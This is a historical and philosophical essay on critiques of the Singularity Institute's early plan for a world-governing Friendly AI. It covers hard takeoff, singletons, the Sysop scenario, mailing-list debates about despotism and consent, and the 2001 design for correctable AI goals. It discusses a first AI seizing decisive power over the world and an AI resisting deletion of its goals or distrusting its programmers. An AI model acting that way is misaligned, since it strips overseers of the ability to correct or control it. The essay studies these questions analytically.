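# Legitimacy objections to the Singularity Institute's plan for a world-governing AI

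## The Singularity Institute's plan and four complaints against it

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit whose founders set out in 2000 to build the first machine more intelligent than any human, and to make it benevolent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its research fellow and main author, expected such a machine to gain enough power, possibly within hours, to shape the future of everyone on Earth. Critics replied that a handful of programmers had no right to decide that future for the rest of humanity, however kind their intentions. Most of these critics were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome humans' present biological limits. Most of the argument took place on two email lists during the 2000s.

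### The institute and its plan

Yudkowsky was twenty years old when he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, the couple who funded his research post. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000 and quotes the mission from the institute's early tax forms: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The organisation has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013, and MIRI describes the original goal a little differently, as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. On its account Yudkowsky came to see only between 2000 and 2003 that giving such an AI human values would be a problem. (MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved that problem. In the early 2000s it meant to get there first.)

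It meant to do so with almost no money. In April 2001 Yudkowsky (2001), in the thread *Making HAL Your Pal*, put off an eager volunteer by explaining that the institute had "a total of one full-time guy", himself. His fellowship paid $24,000 a year, and the Atkinses added rent-free housing, until their own finances forced them to stop in November 2002. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, then appealed for another patron and said he would use up his savings if none came forward. The institute's finances had improved only slightly by May 2004. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the first bulletin from the institute he had just joined as executive director, thanked nine donors for the previous two months. One had given $7,000, another $1,200, and the rest between $10 and $200 each. The same bulletin gave the aim as "the world's first artificial general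 intelligence", meaning an AI with the full range of a human mind, and reported that the development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

Before he planned on a small private team, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a much more open project in *The Plan to Singularity*. By the Singularity he meant the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. Volunteers anywhere would help write the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may read and change. Companies would build an industry on top of it, and a nonprofit would pay for the final project. He wanted all this done by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, would otherwise arrive first and that a war fought with it would destroy humanity.

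After the institute's founding, he put a note at the head of the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. The technological timeline had shrunk to "three stages of a seed AI designed by a private research team", and the institute no longer intended to work in the open. This matters for the dispute because outside programmers and rival firms would have seen the code under the open-source plan, and some of them would have worked on it. Even so, that plan was not democratic, and the institute would have funded its last step.

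### Why the first team would decide for everyone

On ordinary assumptions a charity with one full-time worker threatens nobody's freedom. The complaint against the institute needs the institute's own assumptions about AI, at least for the sake of argument. No single text of the period lays them out as one chain of reasoning, but Yudkowsky's writings and those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom supply the following steps:

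1. A small team can build a seed AI, an AI that improves its own design repeatedly until it far exceeds human intelligence.

2. A working seed AI will go through a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence too fast for society to respond.

3. The first AI to go through a hard takeoff can keep every rival from catching up, and can therefore become a singleton: a single agent or order at the top level of decision-making in the world, with no rival able to overrule it.

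4. Once an AI holds that position, nobody outside it can correct its goals.

Conclusion: the first team to succeed settles, through the goals its AI has at takeoff, what kind of future everyone gets.

Yudkowsky's confidence in step 1 was new. In the original text of the plan, Yudkowsky had called a true mind too complex for any one project with a realistic level of funding. The later note cautiously reverses this, suggesting that better theory "may" have made the job possible with fewer resources and keeping the open-source strategy in reserve in case it has not. A seed AI would appeal to a poor organisation because the programmers need only produce something "initially dumber than human" that can redesign itself. From then on the AI does the design work, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next.

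The case for step 2 comes from the institute's main design document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) pointed out that an AI could rewrite its own architecture and add computing hardware, and that transistors run much faster than neurons. He contrasted a slow takeoff of "months or years" with a hard takeoff of "weeks or hours", and called the hard one the "conservative" assumption in the engineering sense. The designer of a benevolent AI should plan for the fastest and most powerful AI, just as a bridge builder plans for more and heavier traffic than anyone expects. This rule of prudence can hold even if a hard takeoff is improbable, but the argument about who decides for humanity requires a real chance of one. Yudkowsky also wrote that he thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely scenario.

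He drew step 3 directly from step 2. The first self-modifying AI to pass the human level would have, "at least in potential, nearly absolute physical power over our world", since it would reach advanced nanotechnology before anyone else. The word "singleton" comes from Bostrom, who defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency" at the top. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful friendly superintelligence would all qualify. Bostrom thought a singleton was a plausible result whenever one party gains a decisive technological lead, because that party can use the lead to stop others from catching up. He thought a singleton might last forever if it had good enough surveillance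 and other security technology.

The institute cared so much about goals because of step 4. Friendly AI, with a capital F, was Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence designed to be, and to stay, benevolent. He ruled out the obvious safeguards. He argued that designers should not count on keeping the AI stupid or misinformed, since that fails in the long run, or assume that anyone can restrain it by force or pull the plug on the first version. They also should not assume that it will need humans as trading partners, a need that keeps many powerful people civil. That leaves only the AI's own goals. Its benevolence has to be in place before takeoff and survive it, and the programmers have to achieve this without making any irreversible errors.

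Yudkowsky had earlier been more relaxed. In a November 1998 message headed *Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) reported Yudkowsky's view that whatever came after the Singularity could take care of itself. Bostrom disagreed. He wrote that several futures might be possible, and that which one came about "might depend on human choices" made beforehand. If Bostrom was right, a further question is whose choices those should be.

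This conclusion is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because a team could settle the future without dictating everything that happens in it. Bostrom allowed that the inhabitants of a singleton, or their elected representatives, might decide its goals, and Yudkowsky expected most moral questions to depend in the end on what each individual wanted. A team could therefore fix who decides what and leave the decisions themselves open, as the drafters of a constitution do. Even then, the team would be setting the rules for billions of people who had never heard of it.

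The conclusion also depends on every step. If takeoff took several years, other laboratories could catch up and governments could step in, and the first team would be one party among many. Yudkowsky knew that this was the usual view among futurists, who imagined the first AIs working within the existing economy and balance of power. On that view, the institute's plan raises roughly the same questions as any ambitious technology company. The objections that follow apply fully only if something like a hard takeoff is a real possibility.

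### The Extropians and SL4 lists

The people who raised these objections mostly knew Yudkowsky from email. The Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, launched the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s, and its culture was libertarian and enthusiastic about technology. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, quoting Wikipedia, names among its members Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Yudkowsky. Members had argued about superintelligence well before the Singularity Institute existed. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the Singularity at length on the list with Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who had popularised the idea.

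The SL4 list began in February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top grade on a scale of how startling an idea about the future is, and it dealt with superintelligence and its possible consequences. A notice of February 2002, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, describes it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, moderated and favoring advanced topics over a return to the basics. People also discussed the institute's conduct there. In 2001, someone on the Extropians list complained about how little of the plan was available to outsiders. Arctic Fox (2001), replying in the thread *Making HAL Your Pal*, sent him to the SL4 archives for recent exchanges on an open-source seed AI and on how the institute should handle the press.

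The critics on these lists tended to take the institute's premises seriously, since people who think superintelligence is a fantasy have little reason to ask who authorised it. They could therefore go straight to the question of authority. But the participants were a few hundred technically minded enthusiasts writing in English, a group very unrepresentative of humanity, so an argument's success on SL4 did not show that it would persuade people elsewhere.

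### Four complaints

The critics were disputing legitimacy, which is the right to hold and use power over others, as distinct from using it well. Suppose a charitable society of five people in a distant capital sends a governor to a province. She is kind and competent, and under her the harvests improve and the courts become honest. But nobody in the province chose her or knew that the society was choosing. A farmer there can be grateful for everything she does and still question her right to govern.

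Legality is a separate matter. In April 2001 the institute announced that the United States tax authorities had recognised it as a public charity. A notice on the Foresight Institute's news page, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave the charity's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building the seed AI that becomes the first AI beyond the human level. The ruling made donations tax-deductible, but tax officials had no power to authorise the project itself.

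Critics of the institute often combined several different worries into a single accusation. This report separates four of them: hubris, despotism, partiality and lack of consent. The critics did not use this division, but without it one cannot tell which worry a given reply was answering.

*Hubris* is the complaint that the team is not fit to make the decision. In the province, the question is whether the five members of the society knew enough about governing, and about this woman, to choose well. Her success suggests that they did, unless they were lucky. The institute set itself a high standard. Yudkowsky wanted a design that would survive even if "the programmers make fundamental philosophical errors". The possibility of such errors is also a reason to question leaving the job to two people. Emerson promised that the institute would not begin any project with a major potential for existential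 risk until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. If the team kept that promise and the proof was sound, that would have answered much of the charge of hubris, but Emerson did not name anyone outside the institute who would check the proof.

The charge of *despotism* is that nobody could resist the power or remove it. Suppose the governor commands the only garrison and no procedure exists for dismissing her. Even if she is kind now, she might change or make a terrible mistake. Bostrom's account of singletons shows why this worry is worse for a world-governing AI than for any province. He observed that when one state goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and better-run societies nearby offer a model for reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours to provide these remedies. Some of the institute's correspondents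 evidently shared this worry early on. Yudkowsky mentioned people who held that no truly Friendly AI would take such power even temporarily, and he rejected their view. He was already speculating about a superintelligence that would control physical resources everywhere and block every act of harm, which he called the Sysop scenario.

The complaint of *partiality* is about whose values are in charge. Suppose the five members of the society belong to a small sect, and the governor closes every market in the province on the sect's holy day. The complaint would stand even if she were an excellent administrator and the province could dismiss her. She could meet it completely by finding out how the people want to live and governing accordingly. Applied to AI, the complaint is that the machine would carry the values of the people who built it. Yudkowsky gave most of his effort to this complaint,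 first in the 2001 design and then in his 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, under which the AI would act on what humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more, thought faster and had matured together. But even if the governor dropped the holy day and followed local custom in everything, she would still command the only garrison, and nobody in the province would have chosen her.

*Lack of consent* is the complaint that nobody authorised the project. A fair vote before the governor set out would have answered it. Her later good conduct cannot, because people who approve of what she has done were still not asked whether she should come. The best evidence for this complaint against the institute is Yudkowsky's own early plan. Its conditions for the easiest and safest path to the Singularity included "no interference from politicians" and technophobes who were busy worrying about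 something else. He expected a substantial part of the population to react badly. He wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI and evade the regulations if those attempts succeeded, and that some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

It is debatable how much weight to give these passages. They predate the institute, and Yudkowsky later called much of the document obsolete, although the changes he listed concern open source, the AI industry and the timetable, not his attitude to regulation. He did see an ethical question in leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory, but he called it "somewhat moot" because word would get out anyway. Hearing about the project would not give people any say in it, and in the same text he hoped it might happen quickly and quietly. He also wrote that he and most of his allies wanted to share the results with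 as much of humanity as possible, but that answers a different complaint.

The four complaints affect one another. If the province can dismiss its governor at any time and keeps her for twenty years, it has given her something close to consent, though late. But consent does not guarantee the power to dismiss her. A province that freely elects a governor for life has consented to her rule but still has a despot, and children born there afterwards have not consented. Fitness is independent of both consent and the power to dismiss, since voters can choose an unfit governor.

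In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, sent SL4 a critique of the institute's guidelines titled *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Its first charge was that the guidelines failed to recognise "the importance of the political process in creating safe AI" (Hibbard, 2003). Taken literally, this means that a team that ignores politics is more likely to produce a dangerous machine, and a good enough proof that the machine was safe would answer the objection. It is also natural to read the charge as a claim that the public is entitled to a say whether or not its say makes anyone safer, which no proof of safety could answer.

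## The charge of enlightened despotism

The charge of despotism had the clearest target of the four complaints, because Yudkowsky had already published a sketch of how a benevolent superintelligence might rule. He called it the Sysop scenario and presented it as speculation near the end of *Creating Friendly AI*. People on the Extropians list were still attacking it a year later, and by then he wished he had never brought it up.

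### The Sysop scenario

Yudkowsky began with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in "polises", computers a few metres across that each hold an enormous population. Egan's polises live in peace with one another, and Yudkowsky could not see why they would. If every new superintelligence founds a polis with its own rules, sooner or later one of them will be an aggressor. If each has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, independently of the others, the probability of at least one aggressor is about 63% among a hundred and above 99% among five hundred. The aggressor then absorbs everyone who is not already protected by another superintelligence.

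Perfect defences would solve that problem but create a worse one, because a ruling class could torture trillions of people inside its own polis and nobody outside could break in to stop it. Yudkowsky called this a "hell polis".

He therefore thought it likely that the first successful Friendly AI would install a single operating system beneath everything, first in the Solar System and later in all of human space. Communities might run on top of it with their own rules, but any attempt to create and abuse a sentient being would fail. People who disliked interference might never notice the Sysop. They could use the matter they owned however they liked, and would get an "illegal operation" error only if they started turning it into a weapon against a neighbour.

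Yudkowsky also described how this might begin. After a hard takeoff, the AI would develop nanotechnology, turn itself into the Sysop (or build one) and sweep the Earth with microscopic machines. It would then offer everyone alive a choice between staying on Earth and uploading (moving one's mind into a computer) with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. Nobody could choose a life without a Sysop. Even on an Earth left to people who had refused the technology, he expected the Sysop to keep a presence, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes", so that nobody there could start a hell polis.

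In a footnote he considered what would happen if people copied themselves so fast that the shares dwindled to nothing. He suggested that nobody could create a new citizen without handing over a minimum allotment of matter, energy or computing power. He meant only to show that the problem had a solution. Still, equal shares for the living and a condition on having children go well beyond preventing violence, and reasonable people would disagree about both.

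He knew this much power would frighten people, but he thought the fear was misplaced. People fear power, he argued, because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and a designed mind need not share that tendency. He admitted that his verdict was "strictly contingent" on power corrupting only humans. He also insisted that the programmers would not be choosing a Sysop. The AI would favour one only if it predicted better results, and if someone showed that the two problems with separate polises were unreal, he would no longer have a reason to expect one.

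Yudkowsky listed several statements that, if true, would lead a Friendly AI to leave humanity in many independent civilisations, and he called them all factual claims. One was that implementing any single underlying moral rule is "morally unacceptable". This is a moral claim, and his critics later said nearly the same thing.

### Sandberg's message and Atkins's answer

In August 2001 Brian Atkins, the institute's co-founder and patron, challenged the Extropians by asking, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?" He wrote that matter has to end up under somebody's control, and that he did not want to spend his life guarding against everyone who could not be trusted with nanotechnology and AI. Anders Sandberg (2001), a Swedish transhumanist, replied on 3 August in *Sysops and enlightened despots*, and Atkins (2001) answered him point by point the same day.

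Sandberg's main argument was that enlightened despots make bad rulers "because they cannot exist." They would need accurate knowledge of what everybody wants, which no human ruler can have. He argued that an AI would face the same problem on a larger scale. It would have to process about as much information as the whole society does, which would make it a large part of that society and one more thing to monitor. Whenever anything else grew more complex, the AI would have to grow as well. Either the AI would limit growth, or society would end up inside a system that spent most of its resources monitoring itself.

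Atkins thought the burden would be more like that of electricity or government today. The Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex entity in its territory, it would store a "recipe" for each new thing it met, and it could station copies of itself wherever people went. This handles new kinds of entity fairly well, but is less suited to interactions between them. A thousand beings form about half a million pairs, and ten thousand form about fifty million, so a guardian that has to follow dealings between people may face a workload that grows faster than the population (though most pairs will never meet). The following May, in *Post Singularity Earth*, Eugen Leitl (2002), another regular on the list, argued that even short-range decisions would require the Sysop to sample many possible courses of action using very detailed models of the people involved. Yudkowsky told him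 to show the numbers and doubted that anyone could calculate how a superintelligence would use its resources.

The information argument resembles Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, and like that case it is stronger against a planner than against a police force. A guardian that only prevents assault can ignore most of people's preferences, but it still needs to know some of them, because an act that is an assault on one person can be a service to another who requested it.

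Sandberg's next premise was that nobody can recognise every threat in advance. Some threats may be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation can establish whether they are dangerous. A Sysop would then have to either let some unknown dangers through or confine everyone to what it can check, which conflicts with the transhumanist hope of open-ended growth. Atkins asked for an example and suggested that the Sysop could simulate anything smaller than itself. Simulation cannot fully answer this, because running a program reveals only what it has done so far, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

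But the Sysop may not need to forecast. It can let people build whatever they like and step in when they aim it at someone else. Sandberg's premise is most worrying for dangers with no such visible last step, such as an experiment that nobody knows is hazardous until it goes wrong.

He added that the guardian might cause the disaster itself. While searching for threats, it could run into one it cannot handle, and humanity would then die because the Sysop had denied people the "dispersal and freedom" that might have saved some of them. Atkins replied that a Sysop in trouble would warn everyone, and that it could abandon the arrangement if a better one turned up. However, a warning helps only if the Sysop recognises the danger in time. Atkins could fairly say that nothing in the scenario stops people from spreading out, and he imagined the Sysop travelling with a transhumanist in their spaceship.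 But people would then depend on the same system wherever they went, and a flaw in it could reach all of them.

Sandberg called stable states "dead states". He proposed "an eternally growing selforganised critical state" in which disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. The term comes from physics, where the standard example is a sandpile. Grains fall on it one at a time until the slopes are just steep enough that the next grain may move nothing or may start an avalanche of any size up to that of the pile. A disaster the size of the whole civilisation would leave nobody to work out countermeasures, so Sandberg's society survives only if it spreads faster than its largest disasters do. Atkins regarded the proposal as gambling, and he was unconvinced that a "messy" future was either safer or more desirable.

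Sandberg conceded that his sketch was messy and hard to analyse, but his rejection of the choice between a Sysop and death did not depend on it. That choice assumes that certain technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating, and that the only way to handle them is to let as few beings as possible have them. He thought both assumptions debatable. Atkins denied relying on them. He said that a catastrophe killing 100,000 people would be bad enough, and that a Sysop would restrict only the use of a technology against others, not access to it. He compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what can develop on top of it. But Americans have amended their constitution 27 times and can impeach the officials who enforce it. Atkins described no way for anyone else to change the Sysop, though it might well change its own mind.

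Most of this exchange is about whether a Sysop would work. Sandberg mentioned the "huge range of ethical problems" with enlightened despots only in a parenthesis, so a convincing demonstration that a Sysop would be competent would have answered nearly everything he argued. Atkins told him that the institute had "pretty much wiped out" references to the Sysop from its website months before, and that the new term was "Transition Guide". But *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute had formally launched seven weeks earlier, still contained the scenario in full. In that document the Transition Guide is the Friendly AI that would probably install the Sysop, so the new name did not remove the problem.

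### Leitl on enforcement

Leitl took up the ethical question in June 2002, in a long quarrel with Yudkowsky under the heading *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* Another subscriber, Lee Corbin, had applauded Yudkowsky for trying to build friendliness into an AI from the outset. Leitl answered that deliberately triggering a Singularity was "dangerously irresponsible". He had already described the institute's plan as a very small group writing its idea of consensus into a runaway AI and enforcing it through a "despot proxy", a phrase Yudkowsky called a misrepresentation. Leitl's argument about enforcement is separate from much of the quarrel, which was about whether the AI would belong to its makers and whether he had an alternative.

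In a discussion of majorities, Yudkowsky argued that even a two-thirds vote of every sentient being on Earth could be morally mistaken, or could have no right to impose its view on the rest. Leitl replied that the advantage of consensus was that no player was omnipotent, and that he did not want to see a "manmade god" make a moral error of any size. Yudkowsky asked what difference the number of players made, writing that a moral system is the same whether it runs on many nodes or one. The next day Leitl said that Yudkowsky had missed the point, and that he himself objected mainly to the enforcement of the rules rather than their exact shape. He called absolute control and absolute enforcement "intrinsically evil", "regardless of the nature of the deity".

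Leitl made two claims. The first is that a mistake by an all-powerful enforcer is worse than other mistakes because nobody can resist the enforcer. Yudkowsky's remark about nodes does not answer this. Although the number of minds that hold a principle doesn't affect whether it is true, it greatly affects what happens if the principle is false. The second claim is that absolute enforcement would be evil even if the enforcer never made a mistake. This is much harder to defend, and Leitl asserted it more than he argued for it.

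Yudkowsky replied that people already stop one another from doing things. He saw no distinction between giving an error message to someone who points a gun and threatening that person with life in prison, except that the error message works better and involves no retribution. He said the same of slavery, which modern societies outlaw imperfectly and a Sysop could make impossible. He seems to be right in these cases, because the victim is safe, nobody goes to prison, and the attacker loses only an option he had no right to.

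But a threat of prison leaves the act possible, which matters when the law is wrong. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help people escape from slavery, and many people broke it. A Sysop enforcing that law would have made it impossible to break. Yudkowsky could say that a Friendly AI would never enforce such a law, but then his argument depends on which rules the AI enforces, and Leitl worried about a power that could enforce any rules at all. Leitl also thought that informal consensus adapts, while an "iron fist" behind fixed rules brings stagnation. The history of slavery partly supports him, because people who broke the law helped to discredit it.

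The two also disagreed about how far enforcement might reach. Leitl described a hard block, which physically stops an action, and a soft one, which adjusts a person's planning so that the forbidden thought never comes up. He said the difference did not matter to his analysis. Yudkowsky called the hard block fine and the soft one "entirely evil", and asked why anyone would confuse them. The distinction is clear and important for people with bodies, but less clear for uploads, whose thoughts and actions would both be computations on hardware that the Sysop controls. If an upload imagined a victim in enough detail to create a mind that suffers, the Sysop would have to interfere with the upload's imagination to protect the victim.

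Yudkowsky also argued that a Friendly singleton would leave him with more choices than he already had. In 2002, he said, the "twin brick walls" of society and physics limited those choices. He added that if several beings had complete control of the hardware, the social rules needed to keep them from destroying one another might be far harsher than anything a Sysop would impose. This is plausible if the singleton is friendly, but the argument only concerns how many options people would have and doesn't address whether those options would be secure.

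### The comparison with physical law

When Leitl called absolute control intrinsically evil, Yudkowsky asked, "Are the laws of physics intrinsically evil?" People don't call gravity a tyrant, even though they can't appeal against it or vote it out.

He had made the comparison at greater length in December 2001, in a reply to the writer Damien Broderick. Broderick had tried gentler names for the Sysop, such as Custodian and Steward, and found the idea rather offensive under any of them. Yudkowsky objected that all these names suggest a human official. He said people see a mind in charge and assume it will boss them around, but a superintelligence's motives could be "just as solid and impartial as physical law". He argued that if the Sysop has no interest in your private life, you are as safe from it as if you lived beyond its reach. He also mentioned Gordon Worley's Unix scenario, a variant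 in which the controlling process is not conscious at all, and asked what difference this would make "except to human psychology" if the same harmful acts were impossible either way.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has an account of freedom on which it makes a great deal of difference. In an interview with Persuasion he traced it to the Romans, who thought that having a master was what made a person unfree, and who illustrated this with a slave whose master is kind and gentle. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, puts it this way: the slave lacks freedom however much latitude the master chooses to give. Pettit's name for this condition is domination. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes his definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that

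1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect some of the choices open to the other.

Interference is arbitrary in this sense when nothing forces whoever interferes to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. It is still arbitrary if whoever interferes does so out of kindness. Sparrow applies this definition to Friendly AI and concludes that it would dominate everyone, because only its own goals would stop it from harming people. Citizens of a free state can contest what their government does and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

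On this account, gravity dominates nobody, because it has no will and cannot choose whether to interfere. A cliff that blocks your path takes away an option, but you do not depend on its goodwill. The Sysop is a mind that could act otherwise if it wanted to, so in that respect it is like the master.

Yudkowsky's best response is that a sufficiently well-designed mind could not want to act against humanity's interests. Sparrow partly accepts this. He says that human freedom would survive if the AI were unable to act against those interests, presumably because its design made such a wish impossible. But he doubts that a mind with such limits would be a genuine agent, and that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers the first doubt by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet are still agents.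 An AI whose goodness was fixed might therefore be a mind and also, as far as domination is concerned, something like a law of nature.

The institute did not, however, describe its AI as fixed. In the same message in which he compared the Sysop to physics, Yudkowsky told Leitl that a Friendly AI would presumably read his objection someday, and that if absolute enforcement really was evil, the AI ought to be able to see this. Atkins had told Sandberg that the AI could give up the Sysop arrangement later. In a December 2001 exchange on SL4, which Jeff Bone (2001) quotes in *Sysop yet again*, Atkins also insisted that nobody was assigning a superintelligence any task, since "Powers decide for themselves what they want to do". He meant this as reassurance, but it would not reassure someone worried about domination. Unlike physical law, such an AI would weigh arguments and decide for itself, so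 people's freedom would depend on what it decided.

An AI could combine the two by having a fixed aim, such as respecting what people want, and changing its methods as it learned. This is probably closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind. But somebody then has to interpret the aim in each case. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit describes paternalism as interfering with people based on your own view of their interests while discounting their view, and he treats it as a clear example of domination. Bone raised a similar objection in 2001. Atkins had said that a Sysop was about creating "the most perfect universe possible", and Bone answered that no definition of such a universe might ever satisfy everyone. He also observed that more safety usually means less liberty. An AI that decides how much liberty to give up for how much safety is making a judgment, so its power is not much like gravity.

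So the comparison with physics fails, at least for the AI that Yudkowsky and Atkins described. But Leitl's stronger claim does not follow. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, and people already dominate one another. A Sysop would free everyone who has a human master, including any future inhabitants of a hell polis, but would itself be a single power over all of them. Someone could consider that power a serious loss and still think the exchange worthwhile. Philosophers also dispute how much weight non-domination deserves. Niko Kolodny, for example, has challenged its place in the theory of what the state owes its citizens.

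Luck supports this point by comparing a friendly superintelligence to God. If people should not want the superintelligence to exist because it would dominate them, they should not want God to exist either, yet many people do. Some Extropians would no doubt have readily accepted that people should not want God to exist. The cases also differ in a way that matters for legitimacy, because people were raising money to build the superintelligence but not to create God.

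### Separating the Sysop from Friendly AI

In June 2002 Yudkowsky, tired of the subject, told Leitl that the Sysop scenario was logically separate from Friendly AI, that he had already stopped talking about it, and that he should never have raised it if it kept people from understanding the basic design. Michael Roy Ames defended him on the list the same day. Ames admitted that he had at first sensed extreme danger and a possible loss of freedom in the scenario. But he thought that critics had confused two ideas that *Creating Friendly AI* unfortunately placed side by side. He saw Friendliness as a specific design that someone meant to build and the Sysop as one wild speculation among many. As he understood it, a Friendly AI would not impose anything on anyone, because it would act only with the consent of the people involved.

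Ames was right that Friendly AI and the Sysop are distinct ideas. A Friendly AI with no more power than a person would still be friendly, and it would rule nobody. His account of consent is harder to accept, because a man who gets an error message when he fires his gun has not consented to it, and Yudkowsky did not claim that he had. Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI would almost certainly object to the shooting, and that its response would depend on its capabilities. This makes the distinction much less useful as a defence, because the institute expected a hard takeoff to give the first AI nearly unlimited capabilities, and a Friendly AI that used such capabilities to stop people from harming one another would be more or less a Sysop.

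Yudkowsky also distanced the project from the scenario by saying that his team would build a seed AI that "must, if necessary, be able to serve as a singleton", rather than a Friendly singleton. He said that human-level minds should not decide whether to have a singleton. Leitl answered that anyone who makes an entity that takes such a decision has certainly made a decision too. Yudkowsky in effect agreed, and responded only to the complaint of partiality, saying that he did not exert undue influence in that decision.

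The qualification "if necessary" does not fully answer the complaint of despotism, because the AI would judge what was necessary. If the governor in the distant province promised to keep the garrison in its barracks unless she found that she needed it, she would still command the only soldiers, even if she kept her promise all her life. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had allowed that the Friendly decision might be never to acquire such power, but had added that "the possibility would still exist in potentia". On Pettit's account, that possibility is enough for domination. Removing it would mean building an AI that could not take control even in an emergency, and such an AI could not be relied on to stop the aggressor that Yudkowsky expected to appear eventually.

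## Programmer independence in the 2001 design

Leitl called the institute's AI a "despot proxy", meaning that it would have too much power and would act for its programmers. Yudkowsky believed that *Creating Friendly AI* already answered the second complaint, partiality. In the document's closing questions and answers, he asked himself who he was to decide what Friendliness is, and replied, "Absolutely nobody!" Once the AI had matured, it would give its programmers' morality no more weight than anyone else's.

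He called this aim programmer independence and hoped for a very strong form of it. Ideally, every competent team would end up with the same AI, so the programmers' only real decision would be whether to make it Friendly at all. He doubted this would happen automatically. The AI would need some correct moral beliefs to start from, much as a seed AI needs some working code.

### Treating statements as evidence

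The simplest way to give an AI a goal is to make the goal correct by definition. Yudkowsky thought this would preserve every mistake the programmers made. Suppose an AI has three goals and the programmers try to delete one. If the AI agrees, its future self will pursue only the other two. Judged by its current goals, that is worse than pursuing all three, so it resists.

His alternative was "external reference semantics". The AI has one top-level goal, Friendliness, but it regards Friendliness as something outside itself that it knows only partly, as an astronomer regards the mass of a distant planet. Its moral beliefs are hypotheses with probabilities attached, and whatever the programmers type is evidence for or against them. This gives the AI a reason to accept correction, because it is more likely to achieve Friendliness if it keeps learning what Friendliness is.

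Yudkowsky illustrated this with some invented numbers. The AI is 90% sure that an action X is Friendly. It believes that if X were unFriendly, the programmers would say so nine times in ten, and that if X were Friendly, they would wrongly call it unFriendly only once in ten thousand. Then they type that X is unFriendly. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that they are right is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999

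A single sentence from a programmer has raised the AI's confidence from 10% to 99.9%. Evidence this strong is different in principle from an order, but a young AI would respond to both in much the same way.

The result depends heavily on the figure of one in ten thousand, and the AI's trust in the programmers comes from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky called this "an unfortunate circularity". He thought it was tolerable because the AI can test how reliable the programmers are. If they claim 95% confidence in a hundred statements, about 95 should turn out to be true. This works well for a claim such as "curiosity leads to discoveries". It works much less well for claims about what is good, because the AI can check those only if it has some other way of finding out what is good.

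The circularity limits how much the programmers can increase the AI's trust in what they say. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that reads about human nature on the Internet and concludes that there is at least a 0.2% chance that its makers are too self-deceived to be trustworthy. After that, their reassurances could never raise its confidence in what they say above 99.8%. If it caught them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it might come to doubt everything they had given it, including its source code.

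### Looking for the causes

An AI that treats statements as evidence will eventually investigate how the programmers found out about Friendliness. Yudkowsky argued that their moral judgments have causes, which he called "shapers", and that the AI should learn these causes instead of copying the judgments. One shaper is the belief that people are morally equal. This belief rests on a more basic tendency to demand a reason before treating two people differently.

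In his example, someone proposes that the AI should give half weight to the wishes of "Pfolk", people whose surnames begin with P. Most people reject this because they see no reason for it. If the proposer then claims that Pfolk are responsible for 90% of all mime performances, her claim is probably false, but by making it she has conceded that unequal treatment needs a reason. An AI that had learned to demand reasons could reject proposals that its programmers had never considered.

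The AI could also correct the programmers. If it works out that a programmer believes something is right because of a shaper and a factual error, it can replace the error with the truth, combine that with the shaper, and reach a different conclusion. When the programmers cannot explain a judgment, the AI treats it as an "anchor", a pointer to whatever happened in their minds, and looks for the cause on its own.

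Yudkowsky argued that this would reduce the programmers' influence because people who must justify themselves look for reasons that others will accept. The more often you ask someone "why?", the more general her reasons tend to become. Many of these reasons are rationalisations, but he thought that did not matter. An AI that learned the stated reasons would end up closer to common ground than the person who stated them, and two AIs with different teachers would differ less than the teachers did. He allowed that the shared reasons are sometimes only cultural. His argument is plausible if the teachers have to convince a varied audience, but a few transhumanists explaining themselves to one another would rarely have to defend, for example, the view that everyone should want to live for a thousand years.

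The last part of the mechanism is "causal validity semantics". The AI models the whole chain of events that produced it, including the programmers' thoughts and keystrokes, and tries to undo anything that interfered with what they were trying to do. Such interference includes typing errors, bad code, and prejudices that the programmers would disown. The guiding rule is that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause, so the AI should not trust a value that came from a lie.

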